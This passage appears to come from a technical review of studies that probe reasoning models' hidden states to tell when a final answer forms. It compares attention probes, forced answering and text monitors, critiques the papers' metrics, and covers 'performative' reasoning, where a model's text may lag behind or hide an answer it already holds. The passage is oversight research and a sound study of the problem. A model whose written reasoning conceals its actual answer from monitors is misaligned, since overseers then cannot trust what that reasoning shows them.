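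It is also unclear whether a window of 64 means 64 sentences or 64 tokens. The equations use sentences, but the description of the sweep uses tokens. A typical gpt-oss-20b trace on MATH-500 has only a few hundred tokens, so a window of 64 sentences would cover nearly all of it and make the probe much like the full-prefix probe of Boppana and colleagues. A window of 64 tokens would cover only a few sentences.

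### Does the latest token carry the signal?

The sweep also compared using the last token with averaging over all tokens in the window. Averaging did worse, and Scalena and colleagues concluded that the most recent token carries most of the information about the boundary. Together with the DeepSeek-R1 results, this suggests that a probe has to pool many tokens to read the option letter but can rely mostly on the latest token to read the stage.

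The effect of averaging over a window instead of using only the last token varies by model and window size. With a window of 64 at the last layer, averaging lowers detection from 95% to 81% for Gemma, but only from 93% to 91% for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-14B, detection is 81% with either method, and with a window of 16 averaging does better, at 85% against 76%. The paper's statement that averaging is worse for every model and setting is therefore too strong.

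Averaging is also a weak form of pooling. In the three-token example, it reduced the probability of B from 96% to 58%, even though token 2 contained the same information in both cases. A poor score for averaging shows that equal weights dilute a signal, but not whether the other tokens contain one. Even the last-token version seems to gain from context. For gpt-oss-20b at the last layer, early fires fall from 15% to about 7% as the window grows from 8 to 256. A direct test would be to keep the local term, drop the pooled term, and measure how well the probe reads the stage from a single token.

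If the contrast holds up, one explanation is that the model uses the two pieces of information at different times. Whether it is still working toward an answer affects what it writes next, so that information is useful at the current token. The letter is useful only when the model is about to write one. Han and colleagues found something similar with single-token probes on logic puzzles. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, the probes read that candidate far better than they read the final answer.

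A simpler explanation is that the two studies probe different tokens. Scalena and colleagues probe only the ends of sentences, where a hidden state may well summarise what came before. The linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 had to work at every token, including those in mid-word. Testing that probe only at sentence ends would show how much of its poor score comes from the choice of tokens.

Pooling also gives a full-prefix probe access to the hidden states over the question, the four options and every earlier step. If one token's hidden state contains a fact about the question and another's contains a fact about option B, the probe can combine them even if the model never has. It can also use an earlier sentence stating that B looks right. In both cases the probe would predict the answer well, but this would not show that the model is holding the answer at the current token.

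Han and colleagues provide some evidence that distant tokens matter. They trained an attention probe that pooled only 64 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe predicted the final answer letter 29.4% of the time a quarter of the way through the trace, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter, and 91.5% of the time by the end. Boppana and colleagues' probe used the full prefix on the same model and averaged 64% over the whole trace. Much of the early signal may therefore lie more than 64 tokens back, perhaps in the question itself.

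The two studies are not closely matched. Only 670 of the 1,000 questions that Han and colleagues sampled produced an answer within the token limit, and they keep this experiment out of their main claims because one of its controls failed. A cleaner test would train one probe on the full prefix and another on the last 64 tokens of the same traces.

The importance of a step, like the stage, is a property of the current step. Nikankin and colleagues trained separate probes to predict it from the first, middle and last token of a step at each layer, but none matched the probe that combined all tokens and layers. So even when a label describes the present moment, the latest token may not contain everything a probe can use.

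### When a probe fails to train

The best probes of Boppana and colleagues reached 72% on the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 73% on the 32-billion-parameter one. But at most layers of the 14-billion model, the probes could not read the answer at all, and results for the 32-billion model also varied erratically between layers. The researchers suspect unstable training.

Each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, so an answer that is readable at one layer should usually still be readable at the next. It would be strange for the information to vanish and return several times from layer to layer. The learning rate may be part of the reason the probes failed at some layers. For the distilled models it was 0.005, five times the value that worked best for DeepSeek-R1. Retraining the probes for those layers at a lower rate, from several random starting points,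 would test this.

Han and colleagues had a more complete failure when they trained full-prefix attention probes on their synthetic puzzles to predict the imminent mention, the candidate the model is about to write next. For Qwen3.5-4B, the training loss improved for only 2 of 12 probes. For Qwen3-8B, the training loss ended between 1.80 and 1.91. Giving every candidate the same probability produces a loss of about 1.79, so these probes had learned nothing useful even about their training data.

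Yet a simpler, single-token probe had already read the same kind of label from Qwen3.5-4B. On the same puzzles, with thinking mode switched off, it predicted the next candidate with 97% accuracy. The positions and exact labels differed, so this does not prove that the information was also available to the attention probes, but it makes missing information an unlikely reason for their failure. Han and colleagues list the probe itself, its optimisation and their label encoding as possible causes. They computed no accuracies for the attention probes.

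A probe's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. If a probe predicts the label on held-out questions, the hidden states must contain something that predicts it. But a probe can score at chance because the information is absent, the probe reads the wrong tokens, its form is too simple, or training never found good parameters. A larger probe can still fail for the last reason. Nikankin and colleagues also tried small transformers that received every token and layer of a step, but these did worse than simpler probes that received only averages. The transformers had all the information in the averages, so lack of information cannot explain their lower scores.

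One faulty probe can also distort an average. At one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, Han and colleagues compared how well probes read the final answer and the imminent mention on MMLU questions, measuring each against its own baseline. Across three random starting points, the final answer led by 32 and 35 points in two runs but trailed by 35 in the third, because that run's final-answer probe had not improved on the validation data during training. The average lead was only 11 points, and Han and colleagues advise against reading it on its own.

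## Measuring how early the answer can be read

A single accuracy figure averaged over the whole trace can't show when an answer becomes readable, because much of the score can come from near the end, when the model has almost finished. The 87.98% that Boppana and colleagues report for their attention probe on DeepSeek-R1 is a macro accuracy of this kind. In their summary for Goodfire, they write that it indicates the probe can identify the final answer "very early into reasoning". That may well be true, but this figure doesn't establish it.

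Suppose a probe is right at every position in the second half of each trace. To reach 88% overall, it then needs an average of only 76% in the first half, because (76 + 100) / 2 = 88. Here are three invented probes with the same macro accuracy:

| Accuracy over the trace | First tenth | First half | Second half | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Rises in a straight line from 76% to 100% | 77% | 82% | 94% | 88% |
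| At chance for the first 16% of the trace, then always right | 25% | 76% | 100% | 88% |

In a 2,000-token trace, the last of these probes reads nothing for the first 320 tokens. A plot of accuracy by position would distinguish all three.

### Three ways to read a partial trace

Boppana and colleagues plotted such curves for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two tests, MMLU-Redux and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each step of a trace, they used the attention probe, forced answering and a text monitor to predict the letter of the model's final answer. The text monitor was a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, given only the question, the options and the partial trace. To average over traces of different lengths, they measured each step's relative position, so step 10 of 40 and step 25 of 100 both count as 25%.

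On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predict both models' final letter with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. The text monitor is much less accurate at first but catches up quickly. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers used a probe trained on MMLU-Redux, all three methods start with low accuracy and improve at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is often performative on recall questions, but that models need it on multi-step questions.

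The paper describes the starting accuracy on GPQA-Diamond as around chance, which slightly understates it for DeepSeek-R1. At the beginning of the model's traces, the probe and forced answering are both wrong about 40% of the time, so at least one is right about 60% of the time. If each method were at chance, with 25% accuracy, at least one would be right at most 50% of the time. Some information about the answer is therefore available early even on the harder test.

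The probe also doesn't always find the answer first. Early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, forced answering is right more often than the probe when the two disagree. For GPT-OSS on the same test, the probe is right more often. A late reading can therefore mean that the probe was slow to detect the answer.

Averaging across traces can hide sudden changes. If every trace jumped from chance to certainty in a single step, but at a different point, the average would still rise smoothly. The gradual curves on GPQA-Diamond could therefore come from answers that form suddenly, as Scalena and colleagues found when they examined forced-answer confidence in individual traces.

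### The gap in slopes

To reduce each pair of curves to one number, Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the two methods improve. They divide the trace into bins of 5%, smooth the accuracies with a quadratic fit, take the difference between the two slopes in each bin, and average over the bins. They call the result the performativity rate:

| Model and test | Probe vs. text monitor | Forced answering vs. text monitor |
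|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The numbers are easier to interpret with a little algebra. Let P(x) be the probe's accuracy and M(x) the monitor's, with x running from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. The average slope of a curve over the whole trace is just its total rise, P(1) − P(0) or M(1) − M(0). The difference between the two rises is

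[M(1) − M(0)] − [P(1) − P(0)] = [P(0) − M(0)] − [P(1) − M(1)]

which is the probe's lead at the start minus its lead at the end. If both methods finish close to 100%, the measure is roughly the probe's initial lead. DeepSeek-R1's 0.417 on MMLU-Redux would then mean that the probe starts about 42 percentage points ahead of the monitor. This reading assumes that the slopes are per full trace and that the monitor improves faster throughout.

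A low rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the text reveals the answer as early as the hidden states do. If the probe's accuracy stayed 30 points above the monitor's from the first step to the last, the rate would be zero, which Boppana and colleagues would count as genuine reasoning. Elsewhere they define performativity as the accuracy gap itself, which would make the same trace highly performative.

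The measure also takes the absolute value of the difference, so it doesn't show whether the probe or the monitor climbed more. Suppose a probe climbs from 30% to 95% while the monitor climbs only from 30% to 50%. The rate would be 0.45, slightly above GPT-OSS's rate on MMLU-Redux, but the model would be working out an answer that its text never reveals. That is a very different problem for oversight from a settled answer followed by padding. The rate alone can't rule this out for MMLU-Redux, but the published curves do, because they show the monitor catching up.

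The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. With 157 GPQA-Diamond questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the 0.012 is better read as no clear difference than as a precise value.

### The monitor's option to abstain

Part of the early gap comes from the text monitor's instructions. Its prompt tells it not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral evidence, and to answer "N/A" instead of guessing when the text shows no clear direction. The probe and forced answering must always pick a letter, so they are right about a quarter of the time even with no information. If "N/A" counts as wrong, a monitor that abstains on every early step scores 0% on those steps, about 25 points below an uninformed probe. This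 scoring also widens the slope gap, because the monitor's accuracy starts lower and has more room to rise.

This is unlikely to explain the main result. DeepSeek-R1's lead on MMLU-Redux seems to exceed 25 points, and the same prompt produced almost no slope gap on GPQA-Diamond. The rule also has a good reason behind it, because Gemini can answer many MMLU-Redux questions itself, and its answers would often match DeepSeek-R1's letter without any clue from the trace.

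The monitor therefore measures how much the text has openly disclosed. A reader who combined the text with some knowledge of the subject could predict more. To separate disclosure from what such a reader could predict, researchers could run the monitor a second time without the "N/A" option and report how often it abstained at each position in the first run.

### Model size

On MMLU-Redux, probes can read the answers of larger models earlier. Boppana and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The last column below converts each macro accuracy into the point in the trace where a probe would have to jump from 25% to 100% accuracy to get the same score.

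| Model | Macro accuracy | Equivalent jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.38% | 59% of the way through |
| 7 billion | 64.46% | 47% |
| 14 billion | 71.81% | 38% |
| 32 billion | 73.41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 87.98% | 16% |

The real curves are less abrupt. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy starts near chance and rises steeply only in the second half. For the three middle sizes, it stays level at a higher value before rising late. For DeepSeek-R1, it rises quickly and then levels off. All five approach perfect accuracy by the end.

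Boppana and colleagues attribute the trend to how difficult the task is for each model. They argue that a large model can recall an answer that a small one has to work out, so the small model relies more on its written reasoning. In support of this, the gap between the probe and the text monitor is smaller for the small models, particularly in the first half of the trace.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The step from 32 to 671 billion parameters, which brings the largest improvement, also changes the base model from Qwen to a different one. Some of the trend could also reflect better probes for the largest model, because the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained less reliably. The researchers left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was too hard for the small models, whose answers concentrated on particular letters.

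### "Wait" and changes in the probe

One might expect a model to stop writing "wait" or "actually" once its answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of inflection point in each trace: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They call a trace high-confidence if the probe gives the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces qualify.

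High-confidence traces contain 0.020 inflection points per step, and the others contain 0.045. At those rates, a 50-step trace would have one inflection point if it were high-confidence and a little over two if it were not. GPT-OSS shows the same pattern at higher rates, with 0.053 per step in high-confidence traces and 0.096 in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that inflection points reflect real uncertainty.

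The paper's abstract goes further, stating that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The rates don't support that. DeepSeek-R1 averages 0.038 inflection points per step overall, which implies that high-confidence traces contain about 28% of its steps and roughly 15% of its inflection points. At those points, the model writes something like "but wait" while the probe's confidence stays high.

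Question difficulty alone could also produce the pattern, because an easy question probably leads to higher probe confidence and also makes the model reconsider less often. Comparing several traces of the same question would remove this confound.

The evidence on timing is even weaker. Boppana and colleagues define a probe shift as a change of 20% in the top answer's probability from one step to the next, and check whether an inflection point, such as a reconsideration, follows within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations are about twice as likely after a shift as in windows without one, but this relationship disappears on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration follows 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of windows without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, reconsiderations are less likely after a shift than in windows without one.

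They also tested the reverse order, with the inflection point first. That made little or no difference for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS inflection points did seem to come before probe shifts. The results change substantially with the window size and the threshold, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple local pattern. The text and the probe therefore don't reliably change together as they did at step 38 of the Python question.

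### Studies that find a late answer

Two other studies found that answers become readable only near the end. In one, the LessWrong study of Gemma-3 27B, a single-token probe could read the answer only in roughly the last 15% of a trace. The author probed only the final 100 tokens of traces that averaged 260, so the study has no data on the earlier part. The answer was readable earlier with a second prompt, which asked for a probability instead of a choice. The author suspects this is because the second prompt told the model to pick an answer first and then work out how confident it was.

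Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested 12 tasks with a probe they call Tele-Lens. It reads one hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, and computes

- h̃ = GeLU(hA)B
- p = softmax(h̃L)

The matrix A compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers and B expands it again, with the smooth non-linear function GeLU in between. L is the model's own output matrix, which normally produces the next-token scores and stays fixed during training. For Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120 numbers per hidden state, A and B together have about 2.6 million parameters. This makes the lens far larger than a linear probe, but it still reads only one token at a time.

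The clearest example of an answer that becomes readable late is in a task called Parity, where the model counts through a sequence to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. After the second-to-last digit, the lens gives Qwen3-32B's final answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability is 0.94. For a 7-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained on all 12 tasks, the probability rises from 0.51 to 0.97 at the same point. In a second task, the model determines whether a path connects two points in a network, and the answer becomes readable only when the model has traced a complete path or loop.

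Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon. They report an early rise in accuracy on MMLU and on a test of common sense, but they regard it as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan, because the early readings are less accurate than the answers the model gives when it has to respond without reasoning. This gap could also reflect the limits of the lens, which reads only a single hidden state, while a model that answers directly can combine information from every token of the question.

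### What explains the disagreement

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study and task | Model | Tokens the probe reads | When the answer becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, MMLU-Redux | DeepSeek-R1 | all so far | from the start on many questions |
| Boppana and colleagues, MMLU-Redux | DeepSeek-R1 | one | barely, towards the end |
| LessWrong study, MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3 27B | one | in the last 40 tokens |
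| Xu and colleagues, MMLU | Qwen3-32B | one | partly, early on |
| Xu and colleagues, Parity | Qwen3-32B | one | after the last digit |

The number of tokens the probe reads explains much of the LessWrong result. Boppana and colleagues' own single-token probe barely beat chance on DeepSeek-R1, and if they had stopped there, they too would have concluded that the answer emerges late. For this reason, the LessWrong author suggests attention probes as a next step.

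A shortage of training data may also have contributed. The LessWrong study had 500 questions and hidden states of about 5,000 numbers each, which makes overfitting hard to avoid. Xu and colleagues' single-token lens, trained on millions of hidden states, did detect an early signal on MMLU. Reading one token therefore makes the signal harder to detect, but probably not impossible.

For Parity, the task itself is a better explanation. In the two sequences that Xu and colleagues print, the digit to be counted makes up 18 of 41 and 9 of 14 digits. When about half the digits match, each remaining digit is about equally likely to match or not, so the running count one digit before the end is almost useless for predicting the final parity. A probe could read the answer early only if the model had already finished the count in its hidden states. Qwen3-32B apparently can't do that, because without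 reasoning it gets 46.8% of Parity questions right, where guessing would give 50%. On MMLU it gets 78.8% right without reasoning and 91.4% with it, so most MMLU answers are available before the trace begins.

*MicroLens* (2026) supports this while keeping the reading method fixed. It applies two lenses, which translate hidden states into words, to questions that the model answers correctly. The answer is often readable before the first reasoning token. But in ordering puzzles, the lenses rank the right answer first in only 7% and 5% of cases, less often than they rank a plausible wrong answer first.

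Models also differ, but it is harder to say how much. One rough comparison is the share of traces with a confident reading at the very start. Xu and colleagues measured how often their lens was confident within the first five tokens, meaning that its entropy was low enough to imply a probability of at least 91% for one answer. On MMLU, this happened for 12.4% of questions with Qwen3-32B and 30.4% with their 7-billion-parameter model. It never happened on Parity with either model. Boppana and colleagues used a stricter condition, which required their probe to stay at 90% or more throughout the trace, yet 41% of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces met it.

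Early readings were more confident for the smaller of Xu and colleagues' two models than for the larger one, so size can't be the only factor. Their training on the 12 tasks made the 7-billion-parameter model's traces much shorter, about 1,250 characters on MMLU against 2,920 for Qwen3-32B, so its first tokens are closer to the answer.

The choice of prediction target explains the least about why the studies' results differ. Xu and colleagues predict the model's own final answer, as do Boppana and colleagues. The LessWrong study predicts the correct answer, but Gemma's own answer differed from it too rarely for this choice to hide a strong early signal.

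A result from Han and colleagues also suggests that the reading method matters on MMLU. They trained an attention probe over the full prefix on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as the Qwen3-32B that Xu and colleagues used. At positions before the trace had referred to any option letter, the probe predicted the final answer with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than always choosing the most common letter. However, those positions may come late in the trace, and Han and colleagues included only positions where the model was about to mention a different option.

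None of these studies ran an attention probe on Parity or a comparable counting task. If such a probe also stayed at chance until the last digit, the answer's late appearance would be due to the task rather than to the limits of single-token probes. Running Tele-Lens on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces would show how much of the 56-point difference between Boppana and colleagues' two probes a better single-token probe could recover.

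## Testing the probe on tasks it was not trained on

Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on MMLU-Redux and applied it unchanged to GPQA-Diamond. Their GPQA-Diamond curves therefore depend both on when the model's answer forms and on how well the probe transfers to a new task. Labelling the answer-formation stage requires forcing the model to answer after every sentence. A probe that transfers avoids repeating this work for each new kind of question.

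### How new is the new task?

Researchers use "unseen" and "out-of-distribution" for tests that differ a great deal:

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | MMLU-Redux to held-out MMLU-Redux questions | Subjects, difficulty and answer format |
| The subject or difficulty | MMLU-Redux to GPQA-Diamond | Four options, A to D |
| The answer format | Open-ended mathematics to multiple-choice science | One short answer that a program can check |
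| The kind of work | Exam questions to writing software or using tools | Perhaps only the model |

Every row uses the same model because a probe's weights are specific to one layer of one model. Another model's hidden states encode information differently and often have a different number of dimensions.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* describes a "generic" probe that was trained on the training questions from all the paper's datasets and tested on each dataset separately. This test shows whether one probe can serve several tasks, but it belongs in the first row because the probe was trained on all of those tasks. A test on a dataset left out of training would belong in a lower row.

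A probe's training target limits which tasks in the table it can be tested on. An option-letter probe has one output each for A, B, C and D, so it has no output for an answer such as 3/2 or for the last six options of a ten-option question. Boppana and colleagues could reuse their weights on GPQA-Diamond only because it has four options, like the test they trained on. Even then, B stands for a different answer in each question, so the probe can't rely on linking certain facts to certain letters. It needs a sign of the model's favoured option that is the same across questions.

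This restriction doesn't apply to stage probes or to probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, because their labels don't depend on what the answer is.

### From MMLU-Redux to GPQA-Diamond

Boppana and colleagues tested their transferred probes on 157 GPQA-Diamond questions. They also tried fine-tuning the probes, that is, training them further on 19 questions from the new task.

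| Model | Accuracy with no further training | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.77% | 67.78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.74% | 50.95% |

Both probes clearly transfer. On 157 four-option questions, the z = 3 threshold that Han and colleagues use corresponds to an accuracy of about 35%, and both probes exceed it. But DeepSeek-R1's probe is 20 percentage points less accurate here than on MMLU-Redux, where it scores 87.98%.

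The GPQA-Diamond scores may be a little too high, because the researchers chose the best layer by its score on the same 157 questions. For DeepSeek-R1 they chose layer 39, whereas layer 32 was best on MMLU-Redux. Someone with a new task and no labels would have to keep layer 32. The effect on the scores is probably small, since probes on most layers between 20 and 60 can read DeepSeek-R1's answer.

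Boppana and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings a negligible improvement, but this is weak evidence that the probe had nothing left to learn about the new task, because fine-tuning may have hardly changed its weights. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, and the probes they trained from scratch on MMLU-Redux at that rate never got above chance. If they also kept their usual batch size of 64, all 19 questions fit into one batch, so each pass updated the weights only once. A higher learning rate and more questions could give a different result.

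MMLU and GPQA-Diamond are also similar tests that differ mainly in difficulty. GPQA-Diamond covers biology, chemistry and physics, and MMLU's 57 subjects include all three, some at college level. Boppana and colleagues used the same prompt for both tests.

### Hard questions or weak transfer?

Boppana and colleagues take the probe's slow rise on GPQA-Diamond as a sign of genuine reasoning, but a probe that transfers badly could produce a similar curve. The signs of a forming answer are probably faint early in a trace and may differ between tests. They should be much easier to read towards the end, when the model has written its choice down. In that case, the curve would rise slowly even if the model had settled on its answer at the beginning.

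The best reply to this objection is that forced answering also rises slowly on GPQA-Diamond. Forced answering uses no trained probe, so poor transfer can't explain the slow rise. If DeepSeek-R1 had settled on its answer at the start, it would probably give that answer when the researchers cut the trace there, as it usually does on MMLU-Redux.

The probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was trained and tested on questions from MMLU-Redux, yet its accuracy also started near chance and rose late. Questions that are hard for a model can therefore produce a slow rise without a change of task, although a poorly trained probe could too.

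The evidence for poor transfer is stronger for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1. When the probe and forced answering disagree at the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, forced answering is right more often on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the probe does better than forced answering on MMLU-Redux but worse on GPQA-Diamond. A harder test should hold back both methods, so difficulty doesn't easily explain why the probe falls behind. Boppana and colleagues suggest that poor transfer may be responsible.

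The average scores fit this reading. If a probe's accuracy rose in a straight line from 25% to 100%, its macro accuracy would be 62.5%. DeepSeek-R1's probe scores slightly above that, and GPT-OSS's scores 12 points below it. Either GPT-OSS's answers become readable very late, or the probe misses some that are already there. The last few steps of each trace could help to decide between these explanations. By then the model has usually stated its answer, so any remaining errors would be mostly due to the probe rather than the difficulty of the task.

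Forced answering can show that the model can't yet give its final answer, but the hidden states might still contain information that predicts it. A probe trained on the rest of GPQA, the larger dataset that includes GPQA-Diamond, could perhaps read GPQA-Diamond answers earlier than either method does now. Another test could use only MMLU-Redux, with the 528 held-out questions sorted by how often DeepSeek-R1 gets them right without reasoning. If the probe's accuracy rose slowly on the hard ones, transfer could not be the cause.

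### From MATH-500 to three other tests

Scalena and colleagues tested their stage probes on tasks less similar to the training task. They trained the probes only on MATH-500 and applied them to AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. AIME 2025 differs from MATH-500 mainly in difficulty, ZebraLogic in subject, and GPQA-Diamond in both subject and answer format.

The paper reports detections, early fires, how often the probe never fires, and how often it fires at exactly the right sentence. The delay is the median distance between the boundary and the firing, excluding early fires. For the new tests, the paper gives only the lowest and highest of the three results.

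| Model | Test | Detected | Early | Missed | Exact | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New tests | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| gemma-4-26B | New tests | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | New tests | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% |

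For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's detection rate drops from 92% to 69% on at least one new test, so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that detection rates "remain equally high" holds for the best results but not the worst. The probe also fires early more often, reporting a settled answer before the boundary. Early fires rise from 6% to as much as 20% of traces for gpt-oss-20b, and from 2% to as much as 21% for Qwen3-14B.

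The paper gives only ranges, not separate results for each model on each of the three tasks, so readers cannot tell which change lowers the probe's performance. If the weakest result came from GPQA-Diamond, the new answer format might be the cause. If it came from AIME 2025, the probe would have difficulty even with harder problems of a familiar kind. For gpt-oss-20b, the weakest result could plausibly be on ZebraLogic, where stopping the reasoning when the probe fires lowers accuracy the most. Confident wrong guesses are common on ZebraLogic, and a probe could easily misclassify them as final answers.

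The traces are also less varied than you would expect from the number of tests, because Scalena and colleagues' filter removes easy questions, where early answers are most likely. Good results on these four tests therefore don't show that a stage probe can recognise an answer that was there from the first sentence.

### What counts as a detection

The paper's table defines a detection as the probe firing no more than two steps after the boundary, but the reported percentages suggest a looser rule. Under that limit, a trace in which the probe fired ten steps late would not count as detected, early or missed. The percentages for those three outcomes would then add up to less than 100%, and should often fall well short when traces are long. On MATH-500, they add up to 98% for gpt-oss-20b, 103% for gemma-4-26B and 100% for Qwen3-14B. In the appendix, they add up to exactly 100% for all 17 versions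 of the Qwen3-14B probe.

The delays support the same conclusion. On the new tests, gemma-4-26B's probe detects 98–99% of boundaries with a median delay of 25–36%. The table describes the delay as a number of steps, while the text describes it as a share of the trace. If it is in steps, half of the firings come at least 25 steps after the boundary. If it is a share of the trace, half come at least a quarter of a trace after the boundary, which is more than two steps in any trace longer than eight sentences. Nearly all firings could not come within two steps in either case.

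"Detected" therefore seems to mean that the probe first fired at the boundary or later. That doesn't fit the result on the new test where gpt-oss-20b's detection rate is 69%. The probe fired early on at most 20% of traces there and missed none, which leaves at least 11% unexplained. That result may use the stricter rule, or the table may contain a mistake.

With the looser rule, a high detection rate is easy to get. A program that ignored the hidden states and always fired at the last sentence would detect every boundary, with no early fires and no misses, but it would be useless because the reasoning would already be over. The detection rate therefore has to be read together with the delay.

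For gemma-4-26B, the boundary often comes 13–23% of the way through a trace. If the delay of 25–36% is a share of the trace, the probe typically fires between 38% and 59% of the way through. A rule that fired halfway through every trace would fire at about the same point, and could detect most boundaries if few of them come late. Scalena and colleagues show that their probes do better than fixed stopping points on the accuracy of early answers, but they don't report the same comparison for detection.

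Exact hits are low on the new tests, at 0–25%, but these figures are also hard to interpret. The probe needs two final-guess predictions in a row to fire, so a perfect probe would always fire one sentence late and score 0%. The paper says that exact hits use a run length of zero, which its formula does not define. If a run length of zero means that a single prediction is enough, the figures are fair. Random guessing in a trace of 30 sentences would be right about 3% of the time, so 20–23% for gpt-oss-20b is far better than chance, while 0–7% for gemma-4-26B may not be.

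Another result favours reading the delay as a percentage of the trace rather than a number of sentences. When a single final-guess prediction is enough to stop gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median stopping point is one sentence past the boundary. Requiring a second prediction should typically add about one more sentence. A delay of nine sentences would be hard to reconcile with that, but 9% of a trace with 20 or 30 sentences is only two or three sentences.

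### The odd result for Gemma

In the table, the probe for gemma-4-26B detected 62% of boundaries on MATH-500, the task it was trained on, and 98–99% on tests it was not trained on. This is unexpected, because a probe should do best on its training task.

The appendix contradicts the lower figure: it reports that the same probe detects 95% of MATH-500 boundaries, with 5% early fires and no misses. For the other two models, the appendix and the main table agree to within three points. Gemma's row in the main table also adds up to 103%, which is more than rounding can explain if each trace belongs to only one category. That row therefore probably contains a mistake. If the appendix is right, Gemma's probe does about equally well on old and new tests, which somewhat supports the paper's claim of robust transfer.

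The two figures may still come from different MATH-500 questions or different training runs. In that case, the 62% could be real, and trace length might explain part of the reversal. A probe has more chances to fire in a long trace, and a late firing still counts as a detection. Harder tests usually produce longer traces, so they should have fewer misses. But longer traces would not obviously explain why early firings fall from 16% to 0%.

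The high figure for the new tests also raises a doubt. Only 39 of Gemma's 90 AIME 2025 traces survive the filter for answers that begin with the same token. Detecting 38 of them would give 97% and detecting all 39 would give 100%, so no result from these traces can lie between 98% and 99%, and the AIME 2025 figure must come from another set. If that set is all 90 traces, 89 detections would give 99%, but the researchers themselves considered the labels on more than half of those traces unreliable.

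### Correctness probes on other datasets

Zhang and colleagues give a full table of how well their correctness probes transfer between datasets. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC or AUROC).

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the probe gives the correct answer the higher score. Suppose a probe scores three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

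AUROC is convenient for testing transfer because it doesn't depend on how many answers are correct or on the score cutoff used to separate correct from wrong. But it doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the scores match actual success rates. If every score on a new task were half as large, the AUROC would stay the same, but a rule that stops the model at a score of 0.8 would never apply. Calibration therefore needs a separate check, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often got worse on new datasets.

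For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC scores are:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in score. On the logic task KnowLogic, the GSM8K probe scores 0.56 and the MATH probe 0.63. A probe trained on KnowLogic itself reaches only 0.67, which is 0.04 above the MATH probe and 0.11 above the GSM8K probe. Transfer therefore explains only part of the drop, and correctness seems to be hard to read on KnowLogic for any probe.

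In the last row, the KnowLogic probe scores higher on all three mathematics datasets than on KnowLogic itself, which shows how much the test set matters. Its score of 0.81 on AIME is slightly above the 0.80 scored by a probe trained on AIME problems, but this is weak evidence that it is better there, because the AIME test set has only 30 questions.

The original paper repeats the experiment with five more models, but its tables contain an apparent error. The scores for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on are the same for every model (0.82, 0.84 and 0.67), although Zhang and colleagues report that probes work better on larger models. The gains and losses calculated from these baselines are therefore unreliable. The scores on other datasets differ between models and may be correct.

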